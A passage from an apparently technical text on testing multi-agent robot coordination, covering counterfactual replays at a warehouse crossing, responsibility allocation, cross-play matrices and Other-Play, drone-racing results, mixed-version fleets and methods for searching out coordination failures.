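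In a stricter version of the fourth property, A and B trade places. If the rule depends on position, they should trade roles too. Reddi and Vinnicombe trained two networks, one of which always drove straight while the other always avoided it. That pair would probably pass the version in the table and fail this one.

### Yielding to a robot or slowing at a place

None of these formulas shows why a robot slowed. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) give a reason to investigate the cause in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*. They trained four agents in a game where each earned rewards by predicting the others' actions. Agents with memory and normal observations scored 9.97, while agents of the same design that received no observations scored 8.94. During training, the agents had settled into such regular behaviour that they hardly needed to observe one another. Scores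 fell by about half when partners with fixed routines replaced two of the agents.

The same could happen at the crossing. If A usually came through at a particular moment during training, B may have learned to slow down near the square on every trip. The recording would look like deference as long as A arrived at its usual time.

A counterfactual test changes one fact about an encounter and works out what would have happened. *CaFe* (Tung, Phoolari and colleagues, 2026) applies a version called the ghost test to recorded traffic. When a vehicle slows, stops or changes lane, the test launches a simulated copy from the vehicle's actual position and moves it along the same path as if the vehicle had not reacted. If the copy meets another road user that reached the meeting point first, the test attributes the reaction to that road user. If the copy reaches a red stop line first, the test attributes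 the reaction to the signal. The test could attribute an average of 10.2 reactions per scene, including 1.6 to red lights.

In the warehouse example, B begins to slow at 5 seconds, when it is 3.5 metres from the square. Its ghost continues at 1 metre per second and arrives at 8.5 seconds. A entered the square at 8 seconds and is still there, so the test attributes B's slowing to A.

This shows that B had a robot to yield to, but not that B's network responded to that robot, because the ghost drives at a set speed and never runs the network. A checker who has the robots' policies can rerun them in simulation, which is impossible with human drivers. *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour* (2023), an earlier paper on human driving, focuses on necessary causes, where the second driver would not have acted as they did without the first driver's action.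 A checker can test for this directly by removing A and rerunning B's policy from the same starting point.

Other replays show more about the rule. If A started one second later and kept its normal speed, it would enter at 9.0 seconds. B would enter at 8.5 and leave at 10.5, so the two would still conflict, but B would arrive first.

| Change to the encounter | Possible result | What it suggests |
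|---|---|---|
| A removed | B enters at 8.5 s | B's whole delay of 2.1 s was for A |
| A removed | B enters at 10.6 s | B slows here whether or not anyone is coming |
| A starts 1 s later | B goes first and A slows | Roles follow the order of arrival |
| A starts 1 s later | B still waits for A | Roles depend on something else, such as position or the robots' weights |
| A starts 1 s later and a script holds it at 1 m/s | B stops short of the square | B can recover when A does not yield |
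| A starts 1 s later and a script holds it at 1 m/s | Both are in the square from 9.0 s | B relies on A to yield |

The place and A can also each cause part of the delay. If B entered at 9.4 seconds with A removed, 0.9 seconds of its original delay would be due to the place and 1.2 seconds to A. The scripted replays resemble a precaution in Rule 17(b) of the maritime rules. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* explains that this rule requires the stand-on vessel to manoeuvre if the give-way vessel does not do enough.

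If the policy draws actions at random, B may behave differently in a replay for reasons unrelated to A, so the checker should reuse the same random numbers or compare many runs of each kind. An empty crossing may also be unfamiliar to a robot that has only trained with other robots, and B might hesitate for that reason. Delaying A is a milder change, so it is worth trying several delays as well as removing A.

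Tung and colleagues use a related replay to test whether simulated vehicles react to information they should not have. They record a vehicle following a private instruction, then replay the same motion with the instruction deleted and the random numbers unchanged. Nearby vehicles see no difference, so they should move identically in both runs. In a simulator that shared instructions among all vehicles, 82.7% of nearby vehicles were more than half a metre from their positions in the original run after eight seconds. In CaFe, which keeps the instructions private, none were. A checker could use the same method on robots that supposedly exchange no messages, by holding A's visible motion fixed, changing its goal, and seeing whether B's behaviour changes.

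### Measuring each robot's share of the effort

Yielding is often a matter of degree, since two robots may both slow down by different amounts. Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, measure how much of the adjustment each agent makes. They assume that each agent has a desired action u<sup>des</sup>, the one it would take if it could ignore the shared need for safety. The agents' actual actions u are then the ones that minimise

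γ<sub>A</sub>‖u<sub>A</sub> − u<sub>A</sub><sup>des</sup>‖² + γ<sub>B</sub>‖u<sub>B</sub> − u<sub>B</sub><sup>des</sup>‖², with γ<sub>A</sub> + γ<sub>B</sub> = 1,

among all the actions that keep the pair safe. (The full formula has two small extra terms that keep it solvable.) A high γ makes it costly for an agent to depart from its desired action, so that agent adjusts less and carries less responsibility. Remy and colleagues find the values of γ that best reproduce recorded behaviour.

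The safety condition uses a control barrier function b, which is positive when the agents are safe and may fall only at a limited rate. In one of the paper's examples, b is the square of the distance between two agents, minus 1, and its rate of fall may not exceed its current value. Suppose two robots, A and B, are 3 metres apart in a narrow corridor, each set to drive towards the other at 1 metre per second. Then b is 8. At a closing speed of v it falls at 6v, so v can be at most 1.33 metres per second. The planned closing speed is 2 metres per second, so the robots must slow down by a combined 0.67. If γ<sub>A</sub> is 0.9, A makes 10% of that reduction and B makes 90%, so A drives at 0.93 metres per second and B at 0.40.

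A checker has to infer each robot's share of the effort from the observed speeds, and the same recorded motion gives different shares depending on the desired speeds the checker assumes. If both robots had a desired speed of 1 metre per second, B made 90% of the effort. If B was carrying a heavy load and its desired speed was only 0.5, B slowed by 0.10 and A by 0.07, so B's share drops to 60%. If B's desired speed was 0.4, B did not slow down at all and A made the whole effort.

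Remy and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. For recordings of people swapping lanes in a driving simulator, they wrote the desired actions by hand from simple rules. Their model learned that the slower car took more responsibility when a faster one came up from behind, which matched what the drivers did. When both cars started side by side at the same speed, some drivers went first and others gave way, and the model assigned the two cars equal shares in every position. An auditor could easily misread equal shares to mean that both robots yield equally in every encounter, when in fact one of them does nearly all the yielding each time.

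A later version by Remy, Chang and Leung (2026), in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, estimates how likely each possible share is. In artificial data where the split was equally likely to be 80–20 or 20–80, it recovered both possibilities. The researchers had no true shares to compare with for their real data, five minutes of traffic at one intersection, so they tested whether the estimated shares helped to predict movement. Average errors over the next second were about 0.2 metres, compared with 0.41 when they assumed that drivers did what they wanted. They set the desired speed at 10 metres per second for every car, so a driver who slowed for a sharp turn could appear to be making way.

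With trained robots, a checker can choose a better baseline than one speed for all. Remy and colleagues allow the desired action to be the one an agent would take with nobody else present, and the replay with a robot's partner removed estimates that action. If B slows to 0.5 metres per second at the crossing even when alone, the checker can use 0.5 as B's desired speed there and avoid counting the slowdown as deference to the other robot.

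## Whether the convention survives a change of partner

In all those replays, B met A, a scripted stand-in for A, or nobody. If A breaks down in a working fleet, its replacement may have weights from another training run. B and the replacement may then have learned opposite rules for the same corridor. Each could pass every test with its own training partner and still drive into the other. A tester can detect this mismatch only by swapping partners.

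### The cross-play matrix

Suppose an engineer trains robots to pass one another in a corridor and repeats the training four times, changing only the random numbers it starts from. Runs 1 and 2 happen to produce robots that keep right, and runs 3 and 4 produce robots that keep left. A tester pairs robots from every run with robots from every other and records how often both get through. The results, invented for illustration, might be:

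| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Run 1 (keeps right)** | 99% | 98% | 5% | 5% |
| **Run 2 (keeps right)** | 98% | 99% | 5% | 5% |
| **Run 3 (keeps left)** | 5% | 5% | 99% | 98% |
| **Run 4 (keeps left)** | 5% | 5% | 98% | 99% |

This is a cross-play matrix. Its diagonal shows self-play, where both partners come from the same run, and all the other cells show cross-play. With m runs, and X<sub>ij</sub> for the result when policy i meets policy j, the difference between the two averages is

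gap = (1/m) Σ<sub>i</sub> X<sub>ii</sub> − (1/(m(m − 1))) Σ<sub>i≠j</sub> X<sub>ij</sub>.

The gap here is 99% minus 36%, or 63 percentage points, and it measures how far the robots' success depends on conventions private to their own run. No actual pair has a success rate near the 36% average, because every pair succeeds either almost always or almost never. A manager who saw only the average would not learn that robots from runs 1 and 2 can safely share a building.

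*ConventionPlay* (2026) uses such a matrix to define a convention as a set of policies that earn high returns when paired with one another. In its experiments, the matrix showed distinct clusters, like the two blocks above. The sets can overlap, because a policy that adapts to its partner may belong to several. A robot that waits to see which way its partner steers could get past both left-keepers and right-keepers, which would still hit each other. A tester therefore has to check each pair directly, because two robots that both work with a third may not work together.

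High return is a loose standard for robots that can injure people, because a fast pair that occasionally collides may score higher than a slow pair that never does. A tester would therefore fill in one matrix for collisions and another for deadlocks. If the robots start in different places, both halves of each matrix matter. For example, if run 1's robot arrives from the south and run 3's from the west, swapping their starting places creates a different encounter.

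Agents that share a tight space can score much lower with unfamiliar partners than with their own team. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) measured this gap in Overcooked, a simulated kitchen where agents cook together in a cramped room. Agents trained by a standard method scored 18.49 with their own team but 2.99 with ten unfamiliar partners. The second score was 9.81 below that of the policy they started from, so training had made them worse at working with strangers. The paper attributes this to rigid habits about who moves where, which led to deadlocks with partners that moved differently. Agents trained with a machine-discovered learning rule scored only 2.81 with their own team but 9.96 with the unfamiliar partners. Choosing between the two methods by self-play alone would therefore have meant picking the worse one for a mixed team.

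### Other-Play

The matrix became a standard test after Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, asked how separate designers should train agents to cooperate well at their first meeting, a problem called *zero-shot coordination*. In their simplest example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they earn 1 for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained together settle on one of the nine and earn 1, but an agent from another training run will probably have settled on a different one. Two strangers who each pick at random among the nine earn 1/9, or about 0.11, on average. They would earn 0.9 by both choosing the tenth lever, which is the only one that each can single out without having met the other.

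Other-Play is a way of training agents to make that kind of choice. The designer lists the symmetries of the task, meaning the ways of relabelling it that change nothing important, such as swapping two levers that pay the same. In each training episode, the algorithm relabels the world at random for one partner. The policy then has to maximise

E<sub>φ</sub>[ J(π<sup>1</sup>, φ(π<sup>2</sup>)) ],

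where φ is a randomly chosen relabelling and φ(π<sup>2</sup>) is the partner's policy after it. In the corridor, the relabelling would swap left and right, so a partner that keeps right would keep left in half of the episodes. Always keeping right would then fail half the time. Training would favour a rule that looks the same in a mirror, such as letting the robot with the heavier load go straight on while the other stops.

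Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play, a training method that shuffles the colours, in Hanabi, a cooperative card game worth up to 25 points. Players see everyone's cards but their own and depend on hints from their partners. The researchers trained 12 agents by each method, using four network designs, and every pair played 10,000 games. Agents trained in the ordinary way averaged 23.97 with their own partners (self-play) and 2.52 with the others (cross-play). In one pair, an agent used a colour hint to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took it as advice to play the second. Other-Play raised the cross-play score to 15.32 and barely lowered the self-play score. Leaving out the worst of the 12 agents raised the cross-play average to 18.28, so an average can look acceptable even when one agent is a bad partner. The best cross-play score, 22.07, also required an extra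 training task designed for Hanabi.

Other-Play removes only the arbitrary choices that the designer has listed. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) showed that several incompatible policies can still be equally good by Other-Play's standard, and separate runs may pick different ones. They proved that a fixed tie-breaking rule solves the problem as they had formalised it, but concluded that the formalisation did not reflect the field's purpose, which was to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

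### Good scores with siblings, poor scores with strangers

Success with agents from other runs of the same method is weak evidence of success with other partners. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play with two bots. The ordinary self-play bot had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seeds, but averaged 9.15 with the people. The Other-Play bot averaged 15.75 with the people.

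The strong entropy bonus that Forkel and colleagues studied makes separately trained agents almost perfectly compatible with each other in Hanabi, but they score much lower with bots based on human play. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) report that these agents scored 24.48 in self-play and 24.43 when paired with agents from other training runs. The same agents scored 11.64 with bots trained on records of human games and 4.41 with a bot that follows conventions used by human players.

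The choice of test partners can therefore decide the result. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) tested ten separately trained agents for each of four training methods, with partners from four sources. All the partners were new to the agents, but some came from the same procedure that had produced an agent's training partners. Across 96,000 episodes, agents from two common methods depended on that procedure. A tester who uses "unseen" robots produced by the same procedure as the training partners may be measuring little more than self-play.

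### A shared signal or a shared background

Sometimes no option stands out from the others. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, October 2026) studies a game in which two agents must pick the same one of five equivalent cards. Other-Play stops them from always picking green but gives them no way to agree on a card, so they match only by chance. People would solve this by looking at a card and watching where the other person looks.

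The researchers built a version of that for neural networks. Each agent's network produces an attention map, a grid showing how heavily it weighs each part of the image, and each agent receives its partner's map from the previous time step. Training combines Other-Play with an additional penalty,

L = −(1/2T) Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>t</sub> Σ<sub>e</sub> q<sub>t</sub><sup>j</sup>(e) log p<sub>t</sub><sup>i</sup>(e).

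Here p<sub>t</sub><sup>i</sup>(e) is the share of agent i's attention on object e at time t, and T is the length of the episode. The target q<sub>t</sub><sup>j</sup>(e) is large for objects that partner j attends to now or soon after. The penalty is therefore smallest when each agent looks at the object its partner is about to look at.

| Game | Ordinary training: own partner | Ordinary training: new partner | Joint attention: own partner | Joint attention: new partner |
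|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the same card | Solved | Chance (0.2) | 0.872 | 0.823 |
| Collecting apples that need two agents | 0.356 | 0.229 | 0.460 | 0.446 |
| Cooking when only one agent knows the recipe | 167.6 | 104.2 | 143.3 | 132.2 |

In the card game, removing any of the three components (Other-Play, the partner's map or the penalty) reduced cross-play scores to chance. The advantage of combining them was smaller in the kitchen, where Other-Play alone reached 116.8 with new partners and the agents' fields of view overlapped for only about 262 of 400 time steps.

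Two problems make this method hard to apply at the crossing. Joint attention helps agents choose the same thing, but robots at a crossing have to choose different things, and Benintendi and colleagues leave such division of labour to future work. The attention map is also a message, so robots from two manufacturers could use it only if the manufacturers had agreed on its format, which would bring back part of a written protocol. The researchers tested only simulated agents, with no human partners.

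Agents that have not trained together can also coordinate if they start from the same background knowledge. Chirra and colleagues had large language models write policies as computer programs in separate two-hour runs, with no contact between runs. In one Overcooked kitchen, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 200 in self-play and 196 in cross-play, compared with 172 and 36 for networks trained by self-play. Programs written by different models also worked well together. The instructions mattered, because when the researchers asked only for the best self-play score, the more capable models produced programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play scores.

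In the same study, Fable's Hanabi programs scored 14.87 with the bot that follows human conventions, and 20.25 once Fable had a written description of those conventions. A neural network trained partly to imitate a program that GPT-6 Astra wrote from that description scored 21.97, slightly more than the bot scores with a copy of itself. Chirra and colleagues warn that these games are not evidence of safe coordination with people in the real world. The results do suggest that a designer who already knows the partners' convention should include it in training rather than rely on training to discover it.

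Human habits can also provide the shared background. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, trained simulated cars by self-play but penalised them for departing from a policy copied from human drivers. The copied policy reached its goal in 42% of cases when moved from Boston to Singapore. Self-play on maps of Singapore raised this to over 90% and made the driving more like that of people there. Separate runs that start from the same human habits should have fewer arbitrary choices left to make, but neither measure tests whether cars from different runs can share a road.

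### Racing drones with different partners

The most demanding physical test of changed partners comes from the University of Zurich. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) raced 220-gram drones three times round a 75-metre course with seven gates. The drones reached 22 metres per second in real flights. Each drone used its own state and the relative position and velocity of every competitor to set its own thrust and rotation 50 times a second. The researchers compared five training methods.

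| Method | Opponents during training | Average lap in mixed races |
|---|---|---|
| Single-agent | None | 4.93 s |
| Independent | Three others learning at the same time, each with its own network | 5.02 s |
| Fictitious self-play | Earlier versions of itself | 5.06 s |
| League | Earlier versions of itself in 75% of cases, otherwise a fixed pool of 20 policies from the first two methods | 4.96 s |
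| League with a simpler network | As for the league, but the network takes opponents as an ordered list | Not stated |

For the mixed races, Geles and colleagues took four policies from each method, 20 in all. These can form 4,845 groups of four, so they sampled 1,000 groups and ran each from 64 sets of starting positions, for a total of 64,000 simulated races. Single-agent policies won most often but crashed most often. League policies completed the largest share of the race and were only 0.03 seconds a lap slower than the single-agent ones. The simpler network crashed into gates more than into opponents, so information about the other drones can make flying worse if the network processes it badly.

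The league policies had an advantage in these races because their training pool contained single-agent and independent policies. Two of the other four kinds of opponent were therefore familiar in style, so the mixed races only partly test the league policies against unfamiliar opponents.

In another set of simulations, each policy raced against copies of itself, in fields of one to eight drones. The independent policies gave the clearest example of a private convention. Four that had trained together avoided one another almost perfectly, because each had learned a racing line that complemented the others. When one of these policies raced against its own copies, the drones completed only about 60% of the race on average, because they all tried to fly the same line.

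Racing against copies of themselves gave these drones a new partner, because they had not trained as copies. For robots that had, the same test would be ordinary self-play. The diagonal of a cross-play matrix should therefore contain the team that trained together. If an engineer copied Reddi and Vinnicombe's straight-driving network into both robots, perhaps because it had the better delivery times, neither robot would give way.

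Single-agent policies did worst against copies of themselves, with an 85% chance of a collision at the first gate when four raced. League policies completed about 90% of the race with four drones, the largest number they had trained with, and 56% with eight. Averaged over all field sizes, league policies had a crash rate of 23.30%, compared with 77.99% for single-agent policies, a 70% reduction that exceeds the 50% given in the paper's abstract.

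### The human pilot and the claim about safety

Geles and colleagues also raced the league policy against Marvin Schaepper, five times Swiss national champion. Schaepper and the drones each finished every trial when flying alone. In five one-on-one races, the autonomous drone finished every race, while Schaepper completed 53.33% of the course on average. In four races against three drones, he completed 58.33% and they completed 91.67%. The researchers think he took more risks because he was behind, and he agreed that falling back early forces a pilot into riskier lines. The drones also had better information, because a motion-capture system gave them every competitor's position and velocity, while he relied on his drone's camera view.

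The autonomous drone completed every one-on-one race, including one in which the two drones touched in mid-air, so its completion rate does not measure whether it avoided contact. In one of the four three-against-one races, two autonomous drones collided with each other. No drone touched Schaepper's in those four races, but nine races with one pilot are far too few to show that contact with people would be rare.

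Geles and colleagues suggest from these results that training with other agents can produce systems that are "safe by design rather than by restriction", without explicit safety constraints. No separate component blocked dangerous actions, but the reward addressed safety directly. It penalised a drone for coming within 20 centimetres of an opponent and again for a collision. Training also ended 90% of the episodes in which drones collided.

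Under the published settings, the policy is trained to avoid crashes mainly because a crash stops the drone from earning more reward for racing. At a typical 15 metres per second, a drone earns about 0.3 for progress at each control step. Future rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.985 per step, so continuing to fly is worth about 0.3/(1 − 0.985) = 20. The penalty for hitting an opponent is only about 1.15. Under the same formula, a warehouse robot that could knock someone over and keep going would have much less incentive to avoid doing so.

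The engineers also chose how safe the drones would be. Raising the weight on closeness to opponents made them slower and safer, and the researchers selected a value at which four copies completed a little over 89% of the race. The experiments are good evidence that training with varied opponents prevents many collisions. A 23.30% crash rate, and drones that on average get little more than halfway when eight fly together, are poor grounds for leaving out other safeguards. (The researchers also mapped how the network's estimate of future reward changes near opponents, but such a map does not lower the crash rate.)

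### A fleet halfway through an update

Software updates mix policies in a warehouse fleet, though operators rarely intend it. While an update spreads, robots with the old version meet robots with the new one, and a robot returning from a month in the repair shop may have an even older version.

Ordinary software has the same weakness. According to Chameleon Cloud's *UpFuzz*, earlier research traced nearly two-thirds of upgrade failures in distributed systems to mismatched data formats, where one version misreads data written by another. Engineers can compare two file formats line by line, but when robots coordinate by watching each other move, the information is in the movements and there is no written format to compare.

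If a fleet could contain any of ten versions, there are 45 pairings of different versions and 10 of a version with itself, or 55 in all. If the robots approach from different places, such as south and west, each mixed pairing has two arrangements and the total is 100. Simulators can run all of them. For three robots, the count is

10 (all the same) + 90 (two of one version and one of another) + 120 (all different) = 220.

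Testing robots in pairs does not establish whether they can coordinate in threes, as Patil and colleagues showed with agents trained in pairs. A rule such as "let the other robot go first if it slows less" may give no clear result when three robots arrive.

A deployer can cut the number of combinations before sampling any. If operators never run more than two versions on the floor at once, and those two are always consecutive, 19 pairings and 28 three-robot combinations remain. A deployer who can't guarantee this can reuse earlier test results. Version ten adds 10 new pairings and 55 new three-robot combinations, while the other 165 three-robot combinations involve only versions one to nine. The older results remain useful only while the robots, the building and the traffic stay the same.

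When there is time to test only some of the triples, a sensible sample has two parts. The first matches the mix of encounters the fleet will have. If 10% of robots have the new version and robots meet at random, 81% of two-robot encounters are old with old, 18% are mixed and 1% are new with new. Halfway through the update, half of all encounters are mixed. A tester who tries the new version on a tenth of the fleet therefore learns something about mixed encounters but almost nothing about how new robots treat each other, and has to stage those meetings.

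The second part covers rare combinations that a sample based on traffic would miss. Seventeen well-chosen groups of three different versions are enough to test each of the 45 mixed pairs at least once with a third robot nearby. This leaves 103 of the 120 such groups untested. Testers can add some of these at random and concentrate on versions that did badly in pairs.

Staged release is useful, but it does not test how other robots respond to an update. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested a procedure for updating a single simulated robot arm. Each new version went through compatibility checks, a sandbox and a shadow run, and engineers could restore the old version afterwards. Installing updates directly led to unsafe activations in 60% of cases by the sixth round. The staged procedure had none, but its task success was about five percentage points lower.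 The shadow runs revealed 40% of the faults that the sandbox had missed. In a shadow run, the new version calculates what it would do while the old version keeps control, so other robots would react only to the old version's movements. Testing their response to the new version requires cross-play, in simulation or in a closed-off area.

The results then have to lead to decisions about which robots may meet.

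| Finding | What the deployer should do |
|---|---|
| Nobody has tested the two versions together | Keep them apart |
| They collide or deadlock more often together than either does with its own version | Keep them apart, even if the fleet's average looks good |
| Versions 1 and 3 each work with version 2 but not with each other | Remove version 1 before introducing version 3 |
| A version learned one fixed role, such as always going first | Never put two copies of it in the same conflict zone |
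| A combination has passed in pairs but not in threes | Allow it only where a third robot cannot arrive |

The second row needs particular care because an average over many pairings can be high even when one pairing often fails. If 44 mixed pairings succeed 99.9% of the time and one succeeds 50% of the time, the average is still 98.8%.

Training with past versions can make an update easier to introduce. *Learning Heterogeneous Agent Cooperation via Multiagent League Training* (2022) describes training the newest policies in teams where one type of agent runs a past version, and the drone league used its own past policies in a similar way. A manufacturer could do the same with every version still in service. However, a policy adjusted for new partners can lose its ability to work with old ones. *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone* (2023) describes a method meant to prevent this by limiting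 how much the shared part of the network changes and adding separate outputs for partners that behave differently. The manufacturer would still have to retest the old pairings after each round of training.

Restoring an old version puts the fleet through the same mixtures of versions in reverse order, possibly while something is already going wrong. In tests by Qin and colleagues, restoring the old version succeeded in 79.8% of cases where a new one had drifted after activation. An operator who can park every robot, update them all and check the version numbers before restarting avoids a mixed fleet but loses some working time.

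## Searching for failures and bounding how often they occur

Two robots can meet in far more ways than anyone can test, because each can arrive from any distance, at any speed and with any load. Testers use simulation to search for encounters that go wrong, so that engineers can repair the policy, and to estimate how often encounters will go wrong in ordinary use. A sample that suits the search usually gives a bad estimate, because the tester has deliberately filled it with encounters that are likely to fail.

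### Choosing the starting state

The simplest method is to draw starting states at random. At the warehouse crossing, a tester might draw each robot's speed and distance from the square, let the policies run and record the result. If one encounter in 10,000 fails, finding the first failure will take about 10,000 runs on average.

Genetic search uses the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing learned policies, describes the general approach as guiding the search with a score for how close each test comes to a failure. Suppose A and B nearly collide after starting 8 and 8.5 metres from the square, and in another run they nearly collide because B is moving fast. The search combines the distances from the first run with B's speed from the second, changes some of the numbers slightly and runs a new test with them. After several generations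 it may find a collision, if the settings that produce near misses are close to those that produce collisions. If all the settings around a failure produce safe encounters, the scores can't guide the search towards it.

Adaptive stress testing can change the conditions during a test run. At each step, a search program chooses a disturbance, such as a slipping wheel or a late sensor reading. The program receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for using improbable disturbances, so it tends to find the most likely sequence of disturbances that causes a failure. Researchers developed the method to test ACAS X, the designated successor to the TCAS system on airliners.

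A tester can also train a model to predict which starting states will lead to failure, and run only those. According to *FairTest* (2026), INDAGO, a tool that learns from an agent's failures during training, detected 50% more failures than the best earlier method. Another tool, PRT, took half as much effort as random testing to find a failure.

*DreamTest* (2026) identifies two things that can inflate failure counts. Training logs include failures by earlier, less skilled versions of the agent, in situations the final version may handle well. A search that starts from logged failures may also just replay them. *DreamTest* therefore reruns the final agent from each starting state and counts only new failures.

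### When the agents' predictions differ

These methods would work equally well on a single robot. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) adds a signal that exists only in teams. Many learned policies estimate a Q-value for each possible action, which is the total future reward that should follow from taking it, and then choose the action with the highest Q-value. Agents trained on a shared reward should therefore have similar highest Q-values in any situation. A large difference suggests that at least one estimate is wrong.

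The method, called DisQ (short for "disagreeing Q-values"), adds up the differences between all pairs of agents in state s:

D(s) = Σ<sub>i<j</sub> | max<sub>a</sub> Q<sub>i</sub>(o<sub>i</sub>, a) − max<sub>a</sub> Q<sub>j</sub>(o<sub>j</sub>, a) |.

Here o<sub>i</sub> is agent i's observation and a is an action. Suppose a clean pass at the crossing is worth 4 to the team. If A's highest Q-value is 3.9 and B's is 3.7, D is 0.2. If B's is 1.1 instead, D is 2.8. With three agents whose highest Q-values are −50, −52 and −60, D is 2 + 10 + 8 = 20.

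The tester simulates a run from a starting state only if D exceeds a threshold λ. To set λ, Gross and colleagues ran 25 episodes, measured D at the start of each and took the 90th percentile, so that about a tenth of starting states would qualify. With so few measurements, the share that qualified varied widely, mostly between 4.4% and 24.6%. A tester could easily make the share more consistent by measuring D at thousands of starting states, because each measurement takes one calculation per agent and no simulated run.

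Gross and colleagues combined DisQ with random and genetic search in four simulated tasks. Each method had a budget of 1,000 episodes, and they repeated each test 25 times. They counted an episode as a failure if its reward was in roughly the worst 5% of those that random testing produced with the same policy. By this definition, random testing has a failure rate of about 5%, and a failure need not involve a collision.

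In the Speaker Listener task, one agent sends a message and the other has to move to the right landmark. With separately trained networks, which the paper calls decentralised, random testing found 1,250 failures in 25,000 runs, or one every 20 runs. Genetic search with DisQ found 1,008 in 4,444 runs, or one every 4.4. The table gives the share of runs that failed in this and other tasks.

| Task | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
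|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Listener, separate networks | 5.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| Covering landmarks, 2 agents, separate networks | 5.0% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Covering landmarks, 3 agents, shared network | 5.0% | 3.4% | 20.7% | 5.9% |
| Collecting coins, separate networks | 5.6% | 5.2% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Fighting zombies, separate networks | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.4% | 5.5% |

The highest failure rate in the table, for Speaker Listener, comes from a pair that seems to have learned almost no coordination. Gross and colleagues found that the listener ended nearest a wrong landmark in 99.2% of failures and 64.4% of other episodes, or about 66% overall. The standard version of the task has three landmarks, so a listener that ignored the speaker would be wrong about 67% of the time. The two-agent landmark task is better evidence, since agents collided in 47.6% of failures and only 21.7%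 of other episodes.

DisQ made no useful difference in the zombie game, where a knight and a wizard defend a grid. The agents' starting positions accounted for only 0.4% of the variation in reward, so no method of choosing them could have helped much. With three agents sharing a network, DisQ steered the tester towards safer episodes and discarded most of what genetic search would have found. It was also unreliable on partly trained agents, whose Q-values were still poor estimates.

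A gap may also appear only after an episode starts. In the two-agent landmark task with separate networks, 22.3% of failures had a large gap at the start, 59.5% developed one later and 18.2% never had one. Monitoring D throughout each episode would catch more failures, but the tester would have to run every episode, which DisQ avoids.

Many policies have no separate Q-values to compare. A network that copies recorded examples doesn't estimate returns, and several common multi-agent methods train a single estimator for the whole team. The tester also needs access to the networks' internal numbers, which a rival manufacturer is unlikely to provide.

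It is also unclear how much a gap between two agents' estimates explains their failure. In one episode that Gross and colleagues examined, both agents estimated a reward of around −40, and their estimates differed by 4.5, just above the threshold of 3.79. The actual reward was −83.07, so both estimates were too high by about 43, nearly ten times the difference between them. The gap correctly marked a state where the network was unreliable, but it is weak evidence that the agents failed because their estimates differed.

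For conventions, a more basic problem is that two robots can have the same Q-value and incompatible plans. If A and B each learned with partners that yielded, both may have a Q-value of 4 for going first. D is then zero and they collide. The same applies when a robot that keeps left meets one that keeps right. Two copies of one network with identical observations also have a D of exactly zero, even if both will stop and wait forever. DisQ can therefore find doubtful states with little compute for a team that trained together, but it is a poor substitute for cross-play when the partners change.

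### Partners that never yield

A tester can search for a bad partner as well as a bad starting state. Testers usually freeze B's weights and train a new policy for A that earns reward when B does badly. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits Adam Gleave and colleagues with introducing such adversarial policies. In the simulated humanoid contests that Gleave's group published in 2019, some opponents won by collapsing into odd postures, which made the other player stumble without being touched.

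In a cooperative task, a hostile partner can make the team fail most easily by doing nothing. At the crossing, it could park in the square and block B, but that failure would show the tester nothing about how B coordinates. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) calls this self-sabotage and rules it out by requiring that the hostile policy be the best response to some possible partner. This requirement excludes parking in the square, which is never the best response to any partner, but allows a partner that never yields, because always going is the best response to a robot that always yields.

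Suppose robot B has learned to wait whenever another robot is close. A single partner that never yields delays B by only a few seconds. But if such partners enter every 4 seconds and each takes 2 seconds to cross, the floor is never clear for more than 2 seconds at a time. If B's policy waits for 3 seconds of clear floor, B never crosses. No robots collide, so a tester has to measure waiting time to find the problem.

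*FairTest* searches for lopsided outcomes of this kind, using Jain's fairness index. If two robots complete x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> trips, the index is

(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>)² / (2(x<sub>1</sub>² + x<sub>2</sub>²)).

It is 1 if the two robots complete the same number of trips, 0.5 if one completes them all, and 0.69 if one completes 10 and the other 2.

Partners that never yield are a realistic threat. A person who has noticed that the robots always stop may walk out in front of them, and another company's robot may have learned to go first. Making B bolder would shorten its wait but cause collisions with partners that never yield. Parked robots also warrant a separate test, because robots break down in the middle of crossings and a safe policy has to avoid them whether or not stopping there was rational.

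A robot can fail with a hostile partner even when the partner hasn't exploited any weakness. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that making one member of a cooperative team act randomly could severely increase the failure rate. A tester should therefore compare the hostile partner with one that acts randomly. If the robot does equally badly with both, the problem is probably the loss of a useful teammate.

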